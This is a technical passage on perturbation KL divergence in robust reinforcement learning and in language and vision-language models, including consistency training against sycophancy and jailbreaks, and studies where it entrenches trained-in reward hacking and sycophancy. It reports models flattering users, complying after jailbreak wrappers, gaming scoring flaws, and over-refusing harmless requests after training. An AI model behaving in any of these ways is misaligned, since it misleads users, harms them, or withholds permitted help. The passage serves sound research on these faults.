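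D_KL(sg[π(·|s)] || π(·|ŝ)) = −H(sg[π(·|s)]) − Σₐ sg[π(a|s)] ln π(a|ŝ)

The entropy term belongs to the fixed distribution, so training cannot change it. With the target second,

D_KL(π(·|ŝ) || sg[π(·|s)]) = −H(π(·|ŝ)) − Σₐ π(a|ŝ) ln sg[π(a|s)]

Here the entropy belongs to the distribution in training, and lowering the first term means raising that entropy.

Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend putting the target first for this reason. They also report that the reverse order made training less stable, but give no figures.

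The entropy argument is incomplete, because the other term in the reversed formula also depends on π(·|ŝ). That term penalises probability on actions that the target rarely takes, which works against spreading. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian, the target has σ = 0.2 and the means are 0.2 apart. With the target second, the KL is lowest when the altered distribution also has σ = 0.2, so the penalty doesn't make it wider than the target. The recommended direction, with the target first, does spread the actions, because the KL is then lowest at σ = √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. If all observations share one σ, the target widens too, and the next update starts from this larger σ. Minimising the penalty fully three times in a row, with the means still 0.2 apart, would take σ from 0.2 to 0.4.

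A better reason to put the target first is that the reversed penalty would barely correct confident mistakes. Suppose the robot sees a crate and stops with probability 0.90, but with probability only 0.001 when someone alters the image. With the target first, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of stopping is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.899. With the target second, it is 0.009, about a hundredth as large, because it contains the factor 0.001 × 0.999.

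Hu and colleagues also show that the reversed term can appear without anyone adding it. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm they use, rewards entropy and trains the policy towards a distribution determined by the critic's values. If the critic gives an image and its transformed copy the same values, the policy has the same target for both, so training directly on transformed images amounts to using a KL term whose fixed distribution comes second. This holds only once the critic has learned to ignore the transformation, so they prefer to add a KL term explicitly, with the target first.

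In the experiments, a simulated walker learns to run using camera images as input. The training method is DrQ, which trains on several randomly shifted copies of each image and averages their target values, with an added KL penalty that has a weight of 0.1. In one version, labelled as having a fixed target, the penalty's target appears to be the policy's distribution on the original image. In the other, it is the distribution on a second shifted copy.

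| Training method | KL between shifted copies | Standard deviation of target values | Standard deviation of policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0.293 | 0.225 | 5.08 |
| DrQ + KL, fixed target | 0.135 | 0.221 | 5.71 |
| DrQ + KL, shifted copy as target | 0.099 | 0.183 | 4.47 |

Both penalties at least halved the KL, and using a shifted copy as the target also made the critic's targets less noisy. The differences in the policy loss are within the variation between the five training runs. The version with the shifted target has the lower KL trivially, because it trains on the same quantity that the KL column reports, the divergence between two shifted copies. Neither version reverses the direction of the KL, so the experiment does not test the claim about stability.

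### Alterations that change the right action

The choice of perturbation set limits how useful the penalty can be. If the set includes an alteration that changes what the agent should do, lowering the KL trains the policy to ignore information it needs.

Random cropping, one of the most successful transformations in these experiments, can do this. Raileanu and colleagues pad a 64 × 64 image with 12 pixels on each side and cut out a random 64 × 64 window. Suppose a crate occupies the six leftmost columns of the robot's image. If every window is equally likely, 28% of the copies don't show the crate. The penalty still trains the robot to stop when it sees those copies, as it did when it saw the original.

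The cropped copies look like images of a clear corridor. If half of the recorded images show such a crate and the other half show a clear corridor, the clear-looking copies have a mixture of targets, and the KL is lowest when the robot stops for them with the average probability, 0.275. The robot would then stop more often in empty corridors, where its probability of stopping was 0.10 before. With a stop-gradient on the original image, the error at least makes the robot more cautious. Without one, the penalty would also make the robot less likely to stop for real crates.

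Whether cropping is safe therefore depends on where the important objects are. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random shifts and crops gave worse results when the agent was not well centred in the image. Converting images to greyscale or randomly changing their colours carries a similar risk. It helps when colour is irrelevant to the task, but if the amber lamp warns of a crate around the corner, the robot learns to ignore the warning.

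In early research on image classifiers, this fault was called excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that classifiers can fail to respond to changes that alter what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that defences against small perturbations can make this worse. The habitual agents in Suau's Key2Door task had a comparable fault. They ignored the missing key, but they learned to do so from their own routine, not from a penalty.

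Reward can help to choose the transformation. The automatic version of DrAC treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown payoff. Before each update, it picks the transformation with the highest score

recent average return + c √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of updates so far, N is how often it has picked that transformation, and c sets how much it explores. The average covers only recent updates, because the agent keeps improving and old returns would be misleading.

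This version scored 139.7 on the Procgen test levels, where ordinary PPO scores 100. With crops in every game the score was 132.7, so most of the benefit is available without any search. Two more elaborate methods did much worse. A recurrent network that learned to pick the transformation scored 105.3, and a method that learned a new transformation from scratch scored 101.2.

Choosing transformations by training return rules out those that hide something the agent needs during training, but not those that hide a cue that matters only in unfamiliar situations. For example, if the lamp in a building never lights during training, ignoring it doesn't lower the agent's return.

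Low similarity between the network's internal features may be another warning sign. Hu and colleagues trained agents with different transformations and, after 100,000 steps, measured how similar the policy network's features were for two transformed copies of the same image. The cosine similarity was 0.998 for blurring, 0.906 for blending in another picture, 0.854 for random convolutions and 0.536 for rotation. They conclude that transformations with low similarity are complex and need more training updates, and increasing the number of updates did help.

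The low similarity under rotation may have another explanation. The task was to make a simulated figure walk, and rotating the picture changes how far the figure seems to lean. If the right action depends on the lean, the network should respond to the rotation, and extra updates would remove a useful response. Low similarity is a reason to check, before training longer, whether the transformation belongs in the perturbation set.

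The most direct safeguard is to measure the KL before and after training on pairs of observations that differ in something relevant, such as whether the lamp is lit or the crate is present. A large drop shows that the penalty has removed a response the agent needs.

### A weight that changes during training

The right value of λ depends on the size of the rewards. In the three-state example, the best q is 0.865 when λ = 0.1. If every reward were ten times as large, the same λ would have the effect that 0.01 has at the original scale, and the best q would be 0.989. The right λ also depends on the stage of training, since a weight that suits a competent agent may stop a new one from learning.

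Andam and colleagues therefore let λ change. Their approach, Robustness as a Constraint (RaC), asks the designer for a tolerance η, the fraction of the return that the agent may lose under attack. After collecting each batch of experience, the algorithm

1. estimates an upper bound C on the loss under attack;
2. computes the tolerated loss Δ = η|J|, where J is the current policy's return;
3. replaces λ with λ + ν(C − Δ), or with zero if that is negative.

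The weight λ rises while C exceeds the tolerated loss and falls when C drops below it, at a rate controlled by the step size ν. RaC-SA computes C from the reward-based bound given earlier, replacing R_max with the largest reward in the recent data and total variation with the square root of half the KL. RaC-Radial uses the advantage-based bound.

RaC-SA never uses the actual loss in this calculation, which matters because the bound is so loose. With γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100 R_max, so a tolerance of 20% allows a loss of at most 20 R_max. The constant in the bound is 20,000 R_max. RaC-SA's estimate therefore drops below the tolerated loss only if the average KL is below 0.000002 nats, which for a Gaussian policy is a shift in the mean of 0.002 standard deviations. Few useful policies are that steady, so in most runs λ would probably climb to its preset maximum, which was between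 0.05 and 1, and stay there.

The algorithm rescales the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before applying λ. Keeping λ at or below 1 therefore also prevents the penalty's part of a step from exceeding the return's part. To a first approximation, the penalty can stall learning but not reverse it, which gives some protection against the constant policy.

Andam and colleagues tried three tolerances, and measured the return under the value-guided robust Sarsa attack.

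| Environment | Method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. Raising it to 50% cut RaC-SA's return under attack by about half in Hopper and nearly two thirds in Walker2d. A stricter tolerance was not always safer, since RaC-Radial's performance collapsed in HalfCheetah at 10%. Returns varied widely (the standard deviation was about 2,000 for the two Walker2d results at 10%), so small differences in the table mean little.

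They then ran all three types of attack against the best agent for each method. The returns under attack show what tolerance each agent had.

| Environment | Method | Tolerance | No attack | Worst attack | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 50% | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| | RaC-Radial | 20% | 5,903 | 3,728 | 37% |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 20% | 2,276 | 1,074 | 53% |
| | RaC-Radial | 20% | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
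| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 10% | 5,763 | 3,866 | 33% |
| | RaC-Radial | 10% | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

Five of the six agents lost more reward than their tolerance allowed. The comparison is rough, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns and the table gives undiscounted ones. Still, losses this large would be hard to explain if C had been a true upper bound and had ended below the tolerated loss, so training probably ended with the constraint unmet. The practical version also omits a term for the change between successive policies, and that omission alone allows some violation. A designer can therefore tune η but can't rely on it to guarantee a limit on lost reward.

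The method still did well at training robust agents. Compared with a fixed KL penalty, RaC-SA raised the worst attacked return from 3,796 to 4,802 in HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 in Walker2d. In Hopper, RaC-SA had a slightly lower worst attacked return (1,074 against 1,129) and a lower nominal return (2,276 against 3,555). RaC-Radial beat the fixed combination of Radial and the penalty in Hopper and Walker2d but not in HalfCheetah.

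A third version, RaC-Mono, requires only that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next. In Walker2d, its worst return was 1,603, compared with 4,444 for the fixed combination of WocaR-RL and the penalty. Avoiding a decline seems too weak a requirement when the agent starts out fragile.

RaC replaces one setting with several. The search for the fixed penalty covered four weights, while the search for RaC covered up to 48 combinations of four step sizes, four maximum values of λ and three tolerances. Some of RaC's improvement may come from picking the best of a larger group of agents. Training took only 19 minutes longer for RaC-SA than for the fixed penalty, but each extra combination needs its own training run.

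### When training has already used the score

A low perturbation KL is some evidence that a policy is stable, but if the policy was trained to lower that KL, it mostly shows that the optimiser worked. The policy may be stable only for the perturbations it trained on, or the search for those perturbations may have missed the harmful ones.

Nie and colleagues show how narrow the resulting stability can be. They attacked agents with perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 5 brightness levels out of 255. One agent had been trained with the Q-learning penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and another with Radial. Zhang and colleagues' own Atari tests allowed perturbations of only one level. The last column gives the share of actions that a certificate guarantees will not change under perturbations of up to one level.

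| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels | Certified at 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Penalty | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| | Radial | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.5% |
| RoadRunner | Penalty | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| | Radial | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. The penalised agent had a perfect certificate at one level and lost almost every point at five. Radial had the weaker certificate and lost nothing. The certificate was correct, but it covered only the perturbations on which the agent had trained. (The two agents may have trained at different strengths, so the table does not show that Radial is the better method.)

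The penalty can also fail if the search during training is weak, because the KL it finds can be low while the worst-case KL is still high. In the earlier example of a 100 × 100 pixel image, random noise produced only 1/10,000 of the worst-case KL, so training with noise instead of a search could bring the KL under noise down to 0.0001 nats and leave a worst-case KL of around 1 nat.

Training can also make gradient searches fail. It may flatten the network's output close to the original observation, where the search starts, but leave it changing sharply a little further away. The search then has no gradient to follow and returns a low KL. Convex relaxation does not have this weakness.

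The test should therefore use a stronger search than training did. In tests with perturbations above five brightness levels, Nie and colleagues used 30 search steps instead of their usual 10. They also added attacks that try several random starting points, including one that keeps the point where the agent's action has the lowest estimated value.

Testing on kinds of perturbation that training never used gives even better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained agents against plain backgrounds, transforming the observations with random shifts and blended-in pictures, and then tested them against moving video. Their full method combines the KL penalty with a term that makes the critic less sensitive to the transformations. In the walking task, its KL on the trained transformations was about half that of SVEA, an earlier method without these terms (0.205 compared with 0.404). Its score against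 video was 13% higher (508 compared with 450). Average scores were also 4% to 32% higher in the other four tasks, though the results from different training runs overlapped. The stability carried over to video, but performance improved much less than the KL fell. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the critic term.

Comparing a few other measurements from before and after training helps explain why the KL fell. The table shows the typical pattern for each explanation.

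| Why the KL fell | Entropy | Greedy flips, trained perturbations | Greedy flips, new perturbations | KL when a crate appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy ignores its observation | Can go either way | Fall | Fall | Falls to near zero |
| The distribution spread out | Rises | No change | No change | Falls |
| The policy fits only the trained perturbations | Little change | Fall | No change | Little change |
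| The policy became steadier | Little change | Fall | Fall | Little change |

For continuous actions, the shift in the mean action is measured instead of changes in the greedy action. None of these measurements replaces the return under a value-guided or learned attack, since in Walker2d the KL-maximising attack barely hurt either the ordinary or the penalised agent. The final evaluation also needs perturbations or attackers that weren't used to choose between agents, because a test used for that choice is no longer held out.

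### Limiting the network instead of penalising it

A designer can replace the penalty with a network whose output cannot change quickly. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Nie and colleagues use this idea in SortRL, where a network with K = 1 scores each action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε. The best action's score can fall by ε and the second-best action's can rise by ε, so the choice stays the same if the gap between them is more than 2ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of five levels out of 255 has ε = 0.0196, so a gap of 0.04 is enough. The agent can check this while it is running, because the guarantee also holds when the gap is measured on the altered observation.

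The guarantee holds because no step in any layer can increase the largest difference between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. Each unit adds a learned offset to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and adds them up with fixed weights that total less than 1.

Such a network is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its layers produce outputs that are never negative and build up from one layer to the next, so training has to keep subtracting their average, which shifts as the agent learns and visits new states. SortRL therefore trains an ordinary agent first, records up to 100,000 states with that agent's actions, and trains the Lipschitz network to copy them. One loss term rewards choosing the recorded action. Another widens the gap between the network's two highest action scores, up to a chosen size, but only in states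 where the network already chooses the recorded action. The weight on the first term starts high and decreases, so the network learns the task before it learns to be robust.

Under perturbations of five brightness levels, SortRL scored 40,905 in RoadRunner, compared with 43,697 without an attack. It kept the full 21 points in Pong. At 20 levels, it scored 27.2 in Freeway, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method. Without an attack, it had a small loss in two of four simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander.

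Unlike a penalty, a Lipschitz limit does not penalize a policy that stays within it, so a constant policy has no advantage over any other policy within the limit. But the limit restricts how sharply the robot can distinguish similar images, so a crate that only slightly changes a few pixels would be hard to detect, as it would be with a large perturbation set.

SortRL works only with a finite list of actions, so it would not suit a robot that chooses a speed or steering angle from a continuous range. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher stops for floor signs instead of crates, the student will too, and its certificate will guarantee that small pixel changes do not alter that behavior.

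## The same divergence in language and vision-language models

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the prompt and the response so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A vision-language model's observation also includes an image. An evaluator can alter the prompt or the image and measure the perturbation KL as before, but a response contains many tokens, and each one becomes part of the next observation.

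### Scoring one response under two prompts

The usual method scores a single fixed response twice:

1. Sample a response y from the model on the original prompt x.
2. Feed the model x followed by y, and record its distribution over the next token at every position.
3. Repeat this with the altered prompt x̂ followed by the same y.
4. Compute the KL at each position, then sum or average over positions.

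If y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, the KL at that position is

D_t = D_KL(π(·|x, y_<t) || π(·|x̂, y_<t))

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. The model answers "7" with probability 0.90 and "14" with probability 0.10. If the user adds that they think the answer is 14, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40. These are the same probabilities as in the corridor robot example, so the KL at this token is again 0.226 nats.

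The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum of D_t, averaged over responses sampled given x, therefore equals the KL divergence between the model's two distributions over complete responses.

This sum grows with the length of the response. A response of 200 tokens with 0.01 nats at each token has a total of 2 nats, and at that value Pinsker's inequality is uninformative. Dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short responses easier to compare, but it can hide a large change at one decisive word. If the KL is 2 nats at one token and zero at the other 199, the mean is also 0.01 nats. An evaluator should therefore report the largest value and its position along with the mean.

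Sometimes the evaluator has only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, not the whole distribution. The log of the ratio π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π(y_t|x̂, y_<t) then estimates D_t. In the divisor example, this estimate is 0.405 if the response says 7 and −1.386 if it says 14. Its average is the correct value, 0.226, but its standard deviation is 0.54. Another estimate is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the altered probability divided by the original one. This estimate is never negative. In the example it is 0.072 for 7 and 1.614 for 14, with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.46. Both estimates have the correct average only if the tokens were sampled on the original prompt.

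### Fixed responses and free responses

Scoring a fixed response conditions the model on tokens that it might not have generated. Suppose the model starts its response with the number and spends the next 99 tokens explaining it. Once the response has begun with 7, the user's suggestion may have no further effect. In that case, the KL is 0.226 nats at the first token and zero afterwards, so the mean over the 100 tokens is 0.002. But when the model writes its own response to the altered prompt, it gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and may then justify it.

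Because a model samples its words, two free responses to the same prompt can differ in almost every word even when the KL is zero. Comparing free responses therefore requires judging their meaning, for example whether both give the same answer.

The choice of prompt for sampling also matters. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.999, and added text lowers this to 0.5. If refusing and complying are the only two responses, the KL from the original distribution to the altered one is 0.69 nats, and 2.76 nats in the other direction. An evaluator who samples on the original prompt will score almost only refusals, and must sample on the altered prompt to see what the model writes when it complies.

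### Training a model to ignore a cue

Language models often change a correct answer when the user states a different opinion (sycophancy). Suitable text around a harmful request can also get them to answer it when they would normally refuse (a jailbreak). In both cases, the model responds to a cue that should not affect its answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of removing this response.

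Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from earlier work, acts on the model's output. It uses a clean prompt x and a wrapped prompt x̂ that adds the cue. The initial model π₀ generates a response y to x. Training then makes the model π_θ more likely to produce y when given x̂, by minimising −ln π_θ(y|x̂).

This loss contains no explicit KL, but its average over sampled responses is a KL plus a constant. Adding and subtracting ln π₀(y|x) gives

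E[−ln π_θ(y|x̂)] = E[ln π₀(y|x) − ln π_θ(y|x̂)] + E[−ln π₀(y|x)]

= D_KL(π₀(·|x) || π_θ(·|x̂)) + H(π₀(·|x))

where the averages are over y drawn from π₀(·|x). As in DrAC, the fixed target comes first and its entropy H is a constant, so minimising the loss minimises the KL.

At the start of training, π_θ and π₀ are the same model, so this divergence equals the perturbation KL. Later, it compares the trained model on the wrapped prompt with the initial model on the clean one. The loss doesn't constrain the trained model's answers to clean prompts, so an evaluator should measure the perturbation KL again after training.

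The derivation also shows why the source of the responses matters. If another model wrote them, minimising the same loss would minimise the KL divergence from that model's distribution, and training would copy the other model's weaknesses along with its good answers.

Irpan and colleagues introduce activation consistency training (ACT), which minimises the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the wrapped prompt and the frozen activations for the clean one. It compares them only over the ending that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. A preliminary test suggested that this could work, as copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed wrapped prompts raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

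### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For sycophancy, the wrapped prompts contained a multiple-choice question and a user's preference for a wrong option. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only harmful requests that the initial model refused in clean form but answered in wrapped form, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They compared BCT and ACT with training on responses from older models and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the response to the clean prompt relative to the response to the wrapped one.

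| Training method | Avoids sycophancy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Answers harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Older models' responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 5.7% | 75.5% |

The researchers trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each of the last two columns averages two tests.

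BCT improved resistance to sycophancy by about three points, while ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error. Both methods helped more on open models that were more sycophantic to begin with. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, BCT raised avoidance of sycophancy from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%. The older responses in the sycophancy experiment came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, and training on them lowered general knowledge scores by 24 points.

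BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. This is unsurprising because every jailbreak example in the training data had a refusal as its target, so a model that refused everything could have achieved a very low loss. Such a model would be like a policy that ignores its observation. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would solve the problem, but they did not test this. The two tests of harmless requests contain only 191 prompts in total, so the size of the increase in refusals is uncertain.

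Matching activations and matching output probabilities turned out to be different objectives. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT lowered the cross-entropy but moved the activations further apart. ACT brought the activations together but hardly lowered the cross-entropy, so the KL on the fixed responses hardly fell either. Yet ACT raised avoidance of sycophancy in this model from 62.1% to 73.3%, almost as much as BCT, possibly because the KL covers every word of the response, whereas the sycophancy score depends only on the chosen option.

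### Consistency at four places in the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two internal targets to BCT and ACT. MLPCT matches activations inside the network's feed-forward layers. AttCT matches attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. These weights form probability distributions, so AttCT compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

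Across five open models, the internal methods did best on sycophancy. On a scale where the untrained model scores 1, AttCT reduced sycophancy on held-out cues to 0.019 and MLPCT to 0.19, both well below BCT's score. AttCT also gave the largest improvement on jailbreaks, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. Only BCT was effective on some other problems, such as attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. BCT completely removed the effect of these openings. The internal methods had almost nothing to train on, because a language model reads from left to right and its activations for the prompt are the same whatever opening follows.

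The researchers also tested whether training against one problem helps with others. One of these problems is frustration, in which Gemma produces text that resembles distress after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Harmful requests answered | Frustration score | Added compliance from supplied openings |
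|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on frustration nearly doubled the share of harmful requests the model answered. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is right when a user is impatient but not when someone keeps pressing for dangerous information.

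Training with BCT on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy and frustration but not jailbreaks themselves. Irpan and colleagues, using the same model and the same collection of harmful requests, found that BCT cut the share answered from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two studies used different wrapped prompts and training setups, and it's unclear which difference was responsible. BCT evidently needs testing in each new setup, even on a problem it has reduced elsewhere.

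### When the clean answer is already wrong

A perfectly consistent model answers wrapped prompts only as well as it answers clean ones. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could therefore make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered their training examples.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that they had trained to have faults. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to divisor problems and the model confirmed them. These models then also confirmed wrong answers. Other models had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored (reward hacking), to misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful advice (emergent misalignment), or to rely on spurious words in restaurant reviews.

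They applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The table shows how often these two reduced each fault over 20 runs. The average change, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Trained-in fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
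| Sycophancy | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

ACT clearly increased sycophancy. Average sycophancy also rose with BCT, but the number of runs that got worse could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Neither method reliably affected spurious correlations, even though consistency training might seem designed for them.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the Gemini results to how the models behaved before training. Gemini usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, so training extended that behaviour to the wrapped prompts. Their own models were already systematically sycophantic, so the responses those models generated as training targets were often sycophantic too.

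This explains why training might preserve sycophancy, but it doesn't fully explain why training would increase it. If a model wrongly agrees with probability 0.8 on clean prompts and 0.9 on wrapped ones, reducing the KL to zero lowers the probability on wrapped prompts to 0.8. The KL alone would raise sycophancy only if the clean responses were more sycophantic than the wrapped ones. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's example of a clean prompt, which asks for a divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The increase may instead come from how training on these pairs generalises to new prompts.

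The paper's other experiments suggest two further mechanisms, mostly for methods that generate several responses and select or revise them. Training on the model's own responses without selection reduced reward hacking but barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Methods that also selected or revised responses raised sycophancy by up to 7.8 points. So fine-tuning on self-written text may be enough to disrupt a fragile fault like reward hacking, while selection strengthens a stable one like sycophancy. BCT and ACT do not select among responses, so selection cannot explain their results.

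The paper also argues that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent behavior, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, it reports that the KL between a small and a large model's responses was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This KL compares two models on the same prompt, so it shows that reward hacking is more varied but doesn't measure how changing the prompt affects either behavior.

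Ordinary preference training substantially protected models against becoming more sycophantic during consistency training. Consistency training by selection or revision raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, but had almost no effect (−0.2 points) in their instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. An evaluator can check for sycophancy beforehand by reading a sample of the clean responses that will become training targets.

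### Rewarding a model for using an image

Vision-language models often have the opposite problem, because they can ignore an image they need. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained to solve problems with diagrams. In 67% of them, the main error was misreading the image, such as attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

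The model had been trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. A response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model misread the diagram or made a mistake in the algebra.

Their method, PAPO, scores each response under the full image I and under a copy I_mask with about 60% of its patches hidden. It then adds to the training objective

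γ D_KL(π(·|q, I) || π(·|q, I_mask))

where q is the question and γ is a small weight. Training maximises this objective, so it favours responses that become unlikely when the model can't see the image properly. GRPO already subtracts a KL to a reference model, so PAPO's objective contains two different KL terms with opposite signs.

### A reward without a ceiling

A KL penalty can't fall below zero, but a KL reward has no upper limit. Suppose the model, choosing between two answers, gives the right one a probability of 0.90 on the full image.

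| Probability of the right answer on the masked image | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 |
| 0.000001 | 12.11 |

If the mask hides everything relevant, a sensible model would give each of the two answers a probability of 0.5. A lower probability for the correct answer means that the model is confidently wrong about an image it can't see, which isn't evidence of better vision. But each tenfold drop in that probability adds about 2.1 nats to the reward, even though the model's answer to the full image hasn't changed. With total variation distance, the reward could never exceed 1.

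A model can also raise the KL by spreading its probability over irrelevant tokens when the image is masked. If the distribution on the masked image is uniform over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the KL is ln 100,000 minus the entropy of the distribution on the full image. For a confident model, that is close to 11.5 nats. The same weights produce both distributions, so the model can start to put probability on irrelevant tokens for the full image too.

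PAPO's failures fit this pattern. In a collapsed model, the entropy of both distributions rose, the reward for correct answers fell, and the responses filled with unrelated words. A three-billion-parameter model had its best average accuracy, 49.9%, with γ = 0.02. With γ = 0.04, its accuracy dropped to 34.4%, below the 47.9% of ordinary GRPO. Larger models collapsed more easily, as did models trained with completely blacked-out images.

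To prevent this, PAPO subtracts a multiple of the policy's entropy on the full image and a multiple of its entropy on the masked image. The first term keeps responses on the full image from becoming random, and the second discourages the policy from raising the KL by scattering probability on the masked image. Penalising only the full-image entropy prevented the collapse, while penalising only the masked entropy delayed it. Using both terms gave the seven-billion-parameter model its best accuracy, 61.7%, compared with 61.1% for the full-image term alone.

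The entropy terms still don't limit the KL. A model that is confidently wrong about the masked image has low entropy and a high KL. This may be why the terms could not keep training from failing at γ = 0.04.

Two of the paper's formulas also contradict its description in words. The KL estimate inverts the probability ratio, which in the divisor example would give an average of 0.149 instead of 0.226. The entropy formula lacks its minus sign, so subtracting the entropy as printed would reward randomness. Anyone reimplementing PAPO should follow the description in words.

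### How much PAPO improves accuracy

The researchers tested PAPO with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant without a reference KL. The figures are average accuracies over eight benchmarks and a more visual subset of one of them.

| Model and base method | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 4.4% |
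| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 5.3% |

The gain of 17.5% is misleading because the DAPO run without PAPO had collapsed late in training. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, repeated the comparison on somewhat different benchmarks, using DAPO's best checkpoint before its collapse. PAPO scored 53.6% and DAPO 52.7%. So PAPO may make training more stable, but its advantage over a run that hasn't collapsed is much smaller.

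Other results suggest that PAPO does improve the use of images. With GRPO, the gains were larger on problems that depend heavily on the image, and perception errors fell by 30.5%. The researchers also added random-noise images to text-only questions. PAPO's accuracy remained competitive, so the model had not simply learned to let any image influence its answer.

### Contrasting harmful and harmless edits

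A high KL between the model's output distributions on the full and masked images could mean that the model uses the picture, or that any change to the picture changes its output. *CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) pairs each image with a strong edit and a weak one to try to separate these explanations. The strong edit removes information by hiding 80% of the patches or cropping to 30% of the image. The weak edit, such as a slight colour change or rotation, keeps the information.

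Let K₋ be the KL from the original to the strongly edited image and K₊ the KL from the original to the weakly edited one. The loss for each selected token is

ln(1 + exp((K₊ − K₋)/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Training lowers this loss by raising K₋ and lowering K₊, so it combines PAPO's reward with the kind of penalty DrAC uses.

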